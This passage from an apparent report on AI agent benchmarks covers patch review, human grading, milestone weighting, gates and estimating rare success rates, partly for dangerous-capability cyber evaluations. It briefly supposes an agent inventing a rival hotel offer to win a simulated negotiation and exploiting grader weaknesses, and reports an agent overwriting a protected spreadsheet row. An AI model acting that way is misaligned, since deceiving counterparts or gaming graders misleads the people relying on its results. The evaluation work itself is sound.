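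An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts (95% interval ±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none good enough to merge into the project as written. Four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the hidden tests had missed. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took.

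The small sample limits what this proves. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, four in a row would fail review about 6% of the time. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR chose only issues with good tests, so the results don't cover code without tests.

METR's later study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is more convincing. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of these. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

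METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. Some rejected patches only had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

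The maintainers worked without the usual automated checks, and the agents could not respond to comments as a human developer normally would. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models. But the result shows that these agents' patches could pass the tests without being acceptable.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests for one specific change, and these tests may reject a different solution that works. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests, though, so this error is probably more common in benchmarks without such screening.

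### Paid work that people grade

Some benchmarks avoid these restrictions by using human graders. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, game development and product design. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

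The researchers first tried detailed rubrics for each project. These rubrics often failed for work such as design, because an agent could satisfy every item and still fall short of a professional standard. Specific questions make verdicts more consistent, but the verdicts can still be wrong if the questions leave out what matters to the client.

Dropping the rubric also means giving up milestones. To measure partial progress, evaluators instead compare two agents' work and choose whichever is closer to acceptable. This ranks the agents but doesn't show which parts of a project either one finished.

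Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an agent's work was acceptable, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost all the work was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted 5% of projects at random would agree 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of the time. The agreement rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how well people can judge good work. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every project that evaluators had accepted, which protects against false passes. They expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work.

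Human grading also takes a lot of time. Three people evaluate each project, and each evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average. Grading one agent on the 230 projects in the private test set therefore takes about 131 hours.

Even with human graders, the benchmark includes only 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork, though 43 met the initial criteria. It excludes physical work such as local photography, work with clients such as tutoring, work that requires a team, and search-engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear. It also excludes back-end software development, which evaluators can't easily inspect on the project's web-based grading platform. Programs can often test back-end software easily, so a benchmark that relies on human graders can leave out tasks that programs could grade.

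In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. That score is now a year old and is probably a poor guide to current agents. Many of the successful projects were creative, including sound effects, audio editing and logos. Agents did some of their best work on these projects, even though they are difficult for a program to grade. So it isn't safe to assume that agents always do worse at work that programs can't grade.

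The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of grader. GDPval, another benchmark of paid work from 2025, covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Mazeika and colleagues describe models as close to human performance on GDPval, while agents at the time could complete almost none of the projects in their own benchmark. An agent that can write a good memo may still be unable to produce a complete set of building plans.

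### Physical tasks

Unlike much software, physical work doesn't come with tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) reviews agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial machines. In its example, a robot has to put a moka pot on a stove. Lifting the pot is a natural milestone, but the pot must also end up upright and stable on the burner. A simulator provides the pot's exact position, but in a real kitchen someone has to install sensors, interpret camera images or go and look.

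Models aren't yet dependable at interpreting the images. FailBench tests whether models can tell if a robot succeeded, and the best of 13 models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a grader recognises, so guessing scores 0.5.

Simulators have exact information, but designers can still write the wrong check. In one analysis of failed attempts in simulation, about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted. These failures may come from faults in the task, which more accurate sensors would not fix.

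*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares about 150 methods of judging robots and finds that the cheaper, faster and more often available a method is, the less trustworthy it is. Human judgement is expensive but close to what the task intends. A robot's own estimate of its uncertainty is almost free, but it describes the robot's model, not the result. The survey lists true-or-false checks of the final state, the most common programmatic check in office tasks, as possible for robots only in simulation.

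Other programmatic checks can work on a real robot if it has the right sensors. For example, a rule might require the gripper to close within 0.25 metres of the table. The check can return the distance to spare, which is 0.15 metres if the gripper closes 0.1 metres away and −0.05 metres if it closes 0.3 metres away. This gives more information than pass or fail, but only about the gripper, so it can't show that the robot picked up the right object.

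### What redesigning a task can and can't recover

Designers can arguably turn most work into something a program can check, even work that might seem to need human taste, such as video editing. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent has to cover every spider in a video game clip with solid black, without changing the clip's length or frame rate. The agent still has to recognise the spiders and use the editing software, but the requirements are objective.

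However, the redesigned spider task no longer has the agent make any creative decisions. Professional editors also choose which shots to keep and when to cut, and an agent could score perfectly on the task without being able to do either. The task is a good test of precise editing, but it provides very little evidence of whether the agent could edit a film.

A program can grade a negotiation if the other side's limit is known. Suppose an agent has to negotiate a hotel rate by email with a language model that plays the hotel manager. The manager opens at $200 a night and has secret instructions not to go below $140. If the agent gets a rate of $155, it has obtained (200 − 155)/(200 − 140) = 75% of the possible discount.

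Negotiating a discount with a simulated hotel manager is an observable, bounded and resettable task. But an agent could get the discount by inventing a cheaper offer from another hotel. A real manager might ask for proof or refuse to deal with the agent again, while the simulated manager may believe the claim. A rule against false claims would help, though someone would have to judge which claims were false. Even then, the result might depend on weaknesses in the model playing the manager, which agents could learn to exploit.

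Simulated robots raise the same problem. Wan and colleagues describe evaluations in which a model generates a video of what the robot would have done. If the video shows success when the real robot would have failed, the robot gets credit because of an error in the simulation.

More specific instructions can also make a task easier, as they did in Milsom's wealth-management tasks. The invented job above shows how this affects a benchmark. Suppose the designer redesigns half of the uncheckable tasks, so that the benchmark now represents 80% of the job. If the agent still succeeds at 20% of the redesigned tasks, the benchmark reports

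(0.6 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20)/0.8 = 42.5%

This is much closer to the true 38% than the original 50% was. But if the clearer instructions raise the agent's success rate on those tasks to 40%, the benchmark score is 47.5%, and most of the improvement disappears. The benchmark covers the same share of the job in both cases, so coverage alone doesn't show how much bias remains.

Designers can check whether redesigning tasks changes what the benchmark measures by keeping some tasks in their original form and having people grade them. If agents do much better on the redesigned versions, or rank in a different order, the redesign has changed it.

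The human-graded tasks can also correct the overall score. Suppose programs can check 60% of a job, and a benchmark has 300 tasks from that part and 50 human-graded tasks from the rest. If the agent succeeds at 150 of the 300 and 10 of the 50, weighting each success rate by its part's share of the job gives the correct estimate of 38%, with a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 44%. The 300 checkable tasks alone would give an interval of 44% to 56%, which is about as wide but misses the true value. At the speed of the evaluators in *Remote Labor Index*, one person could grade the 50 tasks in about 10 hours. However, the correction requires knowing what share of the job programs can check, and nobody has measured that share for most real jobs.

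## Combining milestone results into one score

Once a grader has given a verdict on each milestone, the benchmark needs a rule for turning the verdicts into a score. The usual rule is a weighted average. If milestone i has weight wᵢ, and vᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the partial score is

S = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Suppose an agent completes every milestone in the expense claim except asking the manager a clear question. The designer could weight all the milestones equally, or weight each one by how many minutes a person would need to complete it. Asking the manager takes a person the longest, because they first have to notice that the dates conflict.

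| Milestone | Verdict | Equal weight | Weight by effort (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the account code | Pass | 1 | 6 |
| Save the three receipts | Pass | 1 | 5 |
| Enter the correct total | Pass | 1 | 3 |
| Ask the manager clearly | Fail | 1 | 10 |
| Submit the claim | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 4/5 = 0.80 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

The designer could also make the question to the manager mandatory, so that missing it makes the whole score 0. The same attempt scores 0.80, 0.60 or 0, depending on the rule.

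Effort-based weights keep a milestone's total credit the same when it is split into smaller parts. But human effort is a poor guide to what agents find hard. Among the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that a skilled person could do in under half an hour, agents found only 11% easy (an average partial score above 0.7) and 44% hard (below 0.3). In one task, for example, a pop-up window keeps moving. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent working from screenshots clicks where it used to be.

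### Gates

A gate is a milestone that the agent must pass to earn credit for later ones. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTABENCH*, a framework for testing agents on particle-physics calculations, use this formula:

R = (1/W) × Σₘ (wₘ × cₘ × Π_q S_q)

W is the sum of the weights, cₘ is the credit for milestone m, and the product covers every gate q that comes before m. S_q is 1 if the agent passed that gate and 0 if it didn't, so one failed gate cancels the credit for every milestone after it.

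Suppose an agent enters the wrong total in the expense claim but reaches the other four milestones. With equal weights and no gates, it scores 0.8. If the total is a gate, the agent gets credit only for the account code and the receipts, and scores 0.4. AndroidLens scores its ordered milestones in much the same way, because its grader stops at the first one it can't find.

A gate makes sense when the later work is meaningless without the earlier result. In one of the physics tasks, the agent predicts how often a detector would observe a hypothetical particle and the range of particle properties for which the experiment could find it. The only gate is that the agent must submit valid answer files. After that, each part earns credit separately, so a mistake in one intermediate quantity doesn't cancel the credit for an accurate prediction.

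The predicted number of observations has 40% of the weight, and the two edges of the range have 15% each. Credit for these parts is continuous, so a prediction that is typically wrong by a factor of two earns half the credit. Menzo and colleagues also count an attempt as a pass if it scores at least 90%. The requested plot has 5% of the weight, so an attempt could pass without it.

They used this task to test whether specialist physics tools help agents, with five attempts per agent in each condition. All four agents had higher average scores with the tools, even when every scored part had equal weight. But when only the two edges of the range counted, GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher without the tools (0.836) than with them (0.808). Five attempts are too few to conclude much from that difference. Because the framework saves the credit for each part, anyone can try different weights without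 running the agents again.

### Mandatory milestones

A gate cancels only later credit, while a mandatory milestone can cancel all of it. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tests four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In half of the tasks, the agent gets all its instructions at the start, and the reward is

r = G × Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where G is 1 if the agent met every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. The other tasks involve a conversation with a simulated manager. There, the formula gives half the weight to program checks and half to a rubric, and again multiplies the result by G.

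This rule makes the partial score almost binary. Of the 1,600 attempts, 812 scored 0, 658 received full marks, and only 130 (8%) were in between. In 173 of the attempts that scored 0, the agent had made the right main decision but not completed the required actions. The decision carries 35% to 40% of the weight, but these attempts scored no higher than those that got everything wrong. Rupawalla keeps the individual verdicts so that the two kinds of failure can still be told apart.

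The combined score depends heavily on which requirements are mandatory. In five attempts at one task, GPT-6.1 Sol paid off a truck loan with the correct amount, $33,953.34, but the manager had approved exactly $33,973.81. All five attempts scored 0, though three of them also contained other mistakes. In 31 of 32 attempts at another task, the agent rewrote a review note and lost a fact it was supposed to preserve. Preserving that fact wasn't mandatory and counted for only 7% of the score, so Gemini 4 Argon averaged 0.939 on the task even though it completed it correctly in only one of eight attempts.

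A bank has good reason to require that payments match their approval, even when the difference is $20.47. A milestone should be mandatory if missing it makes the rest of the work useless or harmful. RealMobile's veto on messaging the wrong person follows the same reasoning. If the designer simply considers a milestone important, it should get a higher weight instead.

### Rubric trees

Some benchmarks arrange their criteria in a tree. The top is the whole task, the branches are its parts, and the leaves are individual checks. Each leaf gets a score from 0 to 1, and a formula combines the scores at each branch, working up the tree to a single score for the whole task.

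In *PPT-EVAL*, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) grade 120 PowerPoint tasks with trees of criteria. Each criterion is either critical, such as adding the requested diagram, or non-critical, such as leaving other slides unchanged. They took this distinction from Mind2Web 2, a benchmark of web searches, but changed how the scores combine. As they describe it, a branch in Mind2Web 2 scores 0 if any critical criterion scores 0, and gets the average of its non-critical criteria if all the critical ones score 1.

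Gandhi and colleagues found that this often gave 0 to attempts with real progress. In their formula, critical criteria earn the credit, and failures on non-critical criteria reduce it by at most 0.3:

s = max(0, s_crit − 0.3 × (1 − s_non))

Here s_crit and s_non are the average scores of the two kinds of criteria. If a branch has only one kind, its score is a plain average.

To apply both rules to the expense claim, suppose the total, the question to the manager and the submission are critical, while the account code and the receipts are not.

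| What the agent reaches | Mind2Web 2 rule | PPT-Eval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the question | 0 | 0.67 |
| Everything except the question and the receipts | 0 | 0.67 − 0.15 = 0.52 |
| Only the three critical milestones | 0 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Only the account code and the receipts | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows an advantage of the new formula, which gives no credit for meeting only non-critical criteria. A plain average would give some credit to an agent that does nothing, because it leaves every other slide unchanged. Rupawalla calculated an upper limit on the score for doing nothing in each of the 50 banking tasks. The limit is 0 in 45 tasks and between 0.67 and 0.90 in the other five. The actual scores in those five would probably be lower, since the limits assume that the model grader passes everything it judges.

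The new formula can still give no credit for a little progress. An agent with a quarter of the critical credit and none of the non-critical credit gets 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, which the formula raises to 0. The formula also includes no veto, so an agent that submits the expense claim without asking the required question keeps two-thirds of the credit.

To test the rubrics, annotators produced attempts at 30 tasks, each attempt with a known amount of progress. The rubrics correctly scored all the attempts with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones. They were much less accurate on partial progress, giving a score between 0 and 0.5 to only 44% of attempts with "some progress" and a score between 0.5 and 1 to 62% of those with "significant progress". The scores usually ranked attempts in the right order (Kendall's tau was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match). They are therefore more reliable for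 comparing attempts than for measuring how much of a task an agent completed.

### Missing verdicts

Weights and mandatory milestones also affect how much an undecided verdict matters. Suppose the log leaves out the text of the message to the manager, and the other four milestones pass. The score depends on whether the benchmark leaves the undecided milestone out, as GCPC does, or counts it as a fail:

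| Rule | Leave it out | Count it as a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4/4 = 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Weights by effort | 15/15 = 1 | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| Question to the manager is mandatory | 1 | 0 |

GCPC reports the share of items that its grader could decide. When milestones have different weights, the share of the total weight that the decided milestones carry is more useful. The grader here decided 80% of the milestones, but when weighted by effort, these carried only 60% of the total weight.

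A benchmark can also report a range by counting the undecided milestones first as fails and then as passes. If the agent had also entered the wrong total, its effort-weighted score would be 12/15 = 0.80 with the question left out, but the range would be 12/25 to 22/25, or 0.48 to 0.88.

In the banking tasks, some requirements apply only after the simulated manager gives a particular instruction. If he never gives it, Rupawalla removes the requirement from the numerator and denominator of the score. This is fair to an agent that had nothing to respond to, but an agent's behavior can affect which messages it receives. In one task, Grok 4.7 received a message confirming the route for a payment in all eight attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon never received it. When a requirement depends on such a message, two agents' scores for the same task can cover different requirements.

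### Partial scores and completion on OSWorld 2.0

In the June 2026 results for *OSWorld 2.0*, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but finished only 20.6% of the tasks. The table shows the three leading models. GPT-5.5 always combined several actions in a turn, while the Claude models ran both with and without this option.

| Model | Actions per turn | Completion | Partial score | Average score on unfinished tasks | Cost per finished task |
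|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | $195 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% | $410 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% | $260 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. A finished task scores 1, so the partial score minus the completion rate is the credit from unfinished tasks. The average cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate is the cost per finished task.

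GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 despite finishing fewer tasks, because it got further on the tasks it didn't finish. Opus 4.7's results were closer to all or nothing, and in a separate set of runs it scored 0 on 31% of tasks, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code and direct file edits, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these methods and the visible interface. Direct edits are efficient, but they can break something that the application would have protected. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Mistakes like this could leave an agent with most of the credit but an unfinished task. This is only a plausible explanation, though, and Opus 4.7 failed the same task for a different reason: it missed an approval.

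The reversal may also be partly luck, because the gap in completion is only five or six tasks out of 108. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −4 to +15 points. When Opus 4.7 takes one action per turn, it finishes only about one more task than GPT-5.5. Its partial score is almost the same whether or not it combines actions, so someone who looked only at partial scores would conclude that combining them made no difference.

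Rupawalla found a similar reversal in the banking tasks that involve no conversation. Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 to 0.438) but fewer full passes (38.5% to 42.0%). Gemini had 28 attempts with partial credit, averaging about 0.91, while Opus had four. Gemini's lead therefore came from attempts that nearly passed, although the uncertainty in both averages is large.

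In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 under partial scoring. Opus 4.8's score under partial scoring is 54.8%, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI may have used different settings. Comparing 72.6% with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, which excludes partial credit, would wrongly suggest that agents had become more than three times as good in three months.

Astra's partial score doesn't determine its completion rate. If Astra averaged 43% on the tasks it didn't finish, as Opus 4.8 did, it finished about 52% of all tasks. If it averaged 65%, it finished about 22%, only slightly more than Opus 4.8 did.

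### Why steps are not equal units

Counting completed steps gives every step equal weight. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of the 32-step simulated network attack, and Mythos Preview 22. Counted this way, the results look like steady progress, from half of the attack to about two-thirds.

Mythos Preview averaged about 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with about 16 for Opus 4.6. That is a difference of about 60 steps in total, and 48 of them came from the three attempts in which Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps. Its other seven attempts averaged about 17.7 steps, less than two more than Opus 4.6.

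This suggests that a few steps around the middle are much harder than the rest, and that an agent has a good chance of finishing once it gets past them. The averages can't prove this because they don't show where each attempt stopped. Still, moving from step 16 to step 18 could be a bigger achievement than completing the first ten steps.

AISI estimates that the whole 32-step attack would take a human 20 hours, an average of 37.5 minutes per step. The steps range from scanning the network to reverse engineering software, so few are likely to take close to the average. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and scores progress by milestone. This may correspond better to the real stages of an attack, but it doesn't make the stages equally hard.

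### What unfinished work is worth

The argument against partial scores is that users want finished tasks. In the expense claim at the start of this section, the agent did 15 minutes' worth of a 25-minute job. If the employee knew what was missing, they could ask the manager and finish in 10 minutes, saving 60% of the time, which matches the effort-weighted score. But they have to check the agent's work to find out, and if that takes 12 minutes, the saving falls to 3 minutes, or 12%. The agent also submitted the claim, so if withdrawing it takes more than 3 minutes, the employee would have been better off doing the whole job alone.

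Unfinished work can also do direct harm. In one banking task, agents charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts, and in 23 of those the customer ended up $344.20 short. They had done much of the work correctly, but a real bank would have had to find the mistake and reverse it.

In other cases, unfinished work keeps much of its value. METR's reviewers estimated that fixing an agent's software patch would take about a third as long as the original work. A person could also finish a network attack that an agent left two-thirds done, so a safety evaluator can't treat the partial attack as harmless.

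Full completion can also be a very strict standard. Human participants got perfect scores on only 80% of the PowerPoint tasks that Gandhi and colleagues set, and their average partial score was 0.90. None of the models compared finished any of the longest *OSWorld 2.0* tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, so completion can't show which model is closer to succeeding.

Completion rates can also fail to distinguish between stronger agents when there are few attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each finished the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

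A benchmark should publish the partial score, the completion rate, the number of attempts, the weights and any mandatory milestones. It should also publish the share of attempts that scored 0, which helps explain reversals like the one between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and the share of the weight on milestones that the grader couldn't decide. Harmful actions need their own count, because an average can hide them. If ten attempts all went like the expense-claim example above, the report would list 0 of 10 claims finished, a partial score of 0.80 under equal weights or 0.60 when weighted by effort, no attempts that scored 0, no undecided milestones, and ten claims submitted without asking the required question.

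## Estimating the chance of finishing a task from milestone rates

An agent can average a partial score of 0.8 on the expense claim task without ever finishing it, so a partial score isn't a probability of success. The obvious way to estimate that probability is direct sampling, running many complete attempts and counting the successes. This works well when successes are common but badly when they are rare.

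Suppose an agent's true success rate is 1 in 1,000. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In the other 10% of cases, the evaluators see at least one success and estimate a rate of 1% or more, which is at least ten times too high. They would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and an attempt at a long task can take hours.

Low success rates matter most in tests for dangerous abilities. People use models so much that behavior nobody saw during development can still turn up often in deployment (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a million attempts would produce about a thousand successes.

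### Multiplying the milestone rates

Phuong and colleagues proposed a way to estimate these rates in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Google DeepMind (2024) described the aim as assessing how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails.

Their milestone method starts by assuming that every successful attempt passes the same n milestones in the same order. Finishing the task is then the same event as passing all n of them. The probability of passing the first two is the probability of passing the first, times the probability of passing the second given that the agent passed the first. Repeating this step for the rest of the milestones gives

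P(finish) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₋₁) is the chance of passing milestone i for an agent that has passed all the earlier ones. In an invented network attack with five milestones, the numbers might be:

| Milestone | Chance of passing it, given the earlier ones | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Find a vulnerable server | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Get a shell on that server | 0.7 | 0.56 |
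| Find an administrator's password | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Log in to the database server | 0.4 | 0.112 |
| Copy the customer records | 0.3 | 0.034 |

The estimated chance of finishing is 3.4%.

To measure the rates for later milestones, evaluators start the agent in an environment where the earlier milestones are already complete. Phuong and colleagues used a human-written solution to prepare each starting point. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues instead continued from the agent's own attempts, picking at random among those that had passed the previous milestone.

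The method therefore needs a second assumption: a restarted agent must do as well from that point as an agent that got there unaided.

### Why multiplying lowers the variance

Most complete attempts fail early, so they provide little data on the later milestones. In 100 complete attempts at the network attack, only about 11 would reach the last milestone. The milestone method can test the agent on that milestone 100 times.

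With N complete attempts, the variance of the direct estimate is p(1 − p)/N, where p is the true chance of finishing. With N runs at each milestone, Højmark and colleagues give the variance of the product as approximately

p² × Σᵢ (1/pᵢ − 1) / N

For the network attack, the sum is 0.25 + 0.43 + 1 + 1.5 + 2.33 = 5.51. With N = 100, the variance is 0.000325 for direct sampling and 0.000062 for the milestone method, so the standard deviations are 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. Direct sampling would need about 520 attempts to be as precise. Højmark and colleagues prove that, for the same N, the variance of the product is never higher than that of the direct estimate.

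This comparison somewhat favors the milestone method, because 100 runs at each of five milestones can take longer than 100 complete attempts. If all the milestones take equally long and an attempt ends at its first failure, a complete attempt covers 2.75 milestones on average. For the same total running time, the milestone method's variance is then about a third of the direct estimate's, instead of about a fifth.

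The advantage is greater when success is rarer. If three milestones each have a success rate of 10%, the true rate of finishing the task is 1 in 1,000. The standard deviation of the estimate is about half that rate with 100 runs at each milestone, and about three times that rate with 100 complete attempts.

### Successes that skip a milestone

Suppose another 2% of attempts at the network attack succeed without the administrator's password, because the agent finds a flaw in the database server. The true success rate is then 5.4%, but the milestone method still gives 3.4%, because an agent that takes this route never passes the third milestone and counts as a failure there.

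More runs don't correct this error, even if every verdict is right. With 100 runs, the milestone method has a root-mean-square error of 2.2 points, about the same as the 2.3 points for direct sampling. With 400 runs, the error falls to 1.1 points for direct sampling but only to about 2.0 for the milestone method.

If the restarts are realistic, ignoring other routes can only lower the estimate. In a safety test, an underestimate is the more dangerous error because evaluators may conclude that an agent can't do something it can.

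### Restarts that differ from real attempts

A clean restart can raise the estimate by removing the agent's earlier mistakes. Suppose that half of the attempts that log in to the database server have set off an alarm on the way. These agents copy the records only 10% of the time, because somebody is already cutting off their access, while the others succeed 50% of the time. The average is 30%, as in the table. But if the evaluators prepare a starting point with no alarm, they measure 50%, and the estimate becomes

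0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.6%

although the true rate is still 3.4%. If 2% of attempts also succeed by the other route, the true rate is 5.4%, and the estimate looks accurate because the two errors happen to cancel.

Restarts can also lower the estimate by separating milestones that share a cause. Suppose an agent chooses the right plan in 20% of attempts, and then always passes both milestones of a two-part task. With any other plan, it passes neither, so its true success rate is 20%. If the agent has to choose a new plan at each restart, the evaluators measure 20% for each milestone and estimate 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that the average rate at each milestone isn't enough to limit the chance of finishing.

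Continuing from the agent's own attempts reduces both problems, because the alarms and plans carry over. But if only a few attempts passed the earlier milestone, all the later runs share the quirks of those few.

Some tasks suit clean restarts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The prompt contains the strategy, so the researchers know the correct position before every move and can measure the success rate on a random sample of moves. In a run with no errors so far, each move starts from one of these positions, so the restarts match the real task.

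### What ten failures at every milestone show

Multiplying the milestone pass rates gives an estimate of 0 if the agent never passes one of the milestones, even if the evaluators ran it only a few times. Phuong and colleagues avoided this with a Bayesian calculation. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, Phuong's team ran the agent ten times at each milestone, treated every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, and reported an upper limit with a 97.5% probability of being above the true chance of finishing.

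One task, implementing a research paper, had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all forty runs without expert help, and the milestone method put the upper limit on their chance of finishing the task below 1 in 2,700 (about 0.04%). Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give an upper limit of about 9%. The much lower figure depends on assuming that the agent has to pass four separate obstacles and that its chances of passing them are unrelated.

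The estimate also depends heavily on the number of milestones. After ten failures on each milestone, the average estimate for each is 1/12, so four milestones give (1/12)⁴, or about 1 in 21,000, and eight give about 1 in 430 million.

An agent's chance of finishing a task over many attempts depends on its chance per attempt and on how much progress it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the forty failures to estimate how many tries at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. With 97.5% confidence, the limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. An attacker who has stolen a password usually still has it after a failed login, so the limit of 10 may be closer to what applies in many real attacks.

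Both figures depend on two assumptions, that no other route exists and that the agent never does better in use than in the prepared tests. The forty runs provide no evidence for either.

### The 2024 comparison with direct sampling

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks in which each part depends on the previous one. The tasks had two to eight milestones and involved terminal commands, Python, logic and mathematics. Several came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted the easier tasks and GPT-4o the rest. The researchers ran 100 complete attempts per task and 100 runs per milestone, and the agent had to submit its result at every milestone.

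They graded the complete attempts in two ways. Strict grading required a correct result at every milestone in order, which makes the method's first assumption true by definition. Outcome grading required only the right final answer. The last column of the table is for the expert method described below.

| Task | Outcome grading | Strict grading | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
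| Edit and rerun a script | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 20% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 73% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci number | 29% | 27% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
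| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Average | 58.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 3.0% |

The milestone estimate was lower than the outcome rate on all ten tasks, by an average of 13.8 points. On seven of them, the outcome rate was above the method's 97.5% limit. Chance could explain a few of these seven, where the outcome rate was only just above the limit, but it is unlikely to explain why all ten estimates were too low.

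Comparing the two kinds of grading helps show where the bias comes from. About 12 of the 13.8 points come from attempts that gave the right final answer without passing every milestone in order. The other 1.7 points are the gap between strict grading and the milestone estimate, small enough to be chance. Restarting from the agent's own attempts therefore seems to have worked well, and most of the error came from the first assumption.

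The largest gap was on the scavenger hunt, where each text file contains a puzzle that leads to the next file. In 33 of the 79 successful attempts, the agent didn't pass every milestone in order. It may have found a later file directly, or solved a puzzle but submitted the answer incorrectly. If incorrect submissions were the main reason, the requirement to submit every result caused part of the bias.

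Højmark and colleagues chose these tasks to suit the milestone method, and they expect larger errors on work with more possible routes, such as debugging a large program. The study also provides little evidence about rare successes, which the method is mainly meant to estimate, because only one task had a success rate below 20%. On that task, the agent passed strict grading once in 100 attempts, while the milestone method's upper limit was 0.3%. This was the only clear miss under strict grading, and it isn't strong evidence against the method, because an agent with a true rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 26% of the time.

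The success rates are out of date because both models are several generations old. The bias from missed routes isn't specific to these models, and it could be worse for newer agents if they find more ways to do a task.

### Expert best-of-N

If an agent couldn't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. At each step of the task, the model writes N possible continuations, and software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there.

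The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent is getting. Choosing the continuation at position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, a unit of information. That is 1 bit for the first continuation, 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third. Converting the bits back into a probability gives

P(finish) ≈ Πⱼ 1 / (iⱼ(iⱼ + 1))

where iⱼ is the position the expert chose at step j. If the expert picks the first, second and first continuations in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/24, or about 4%.

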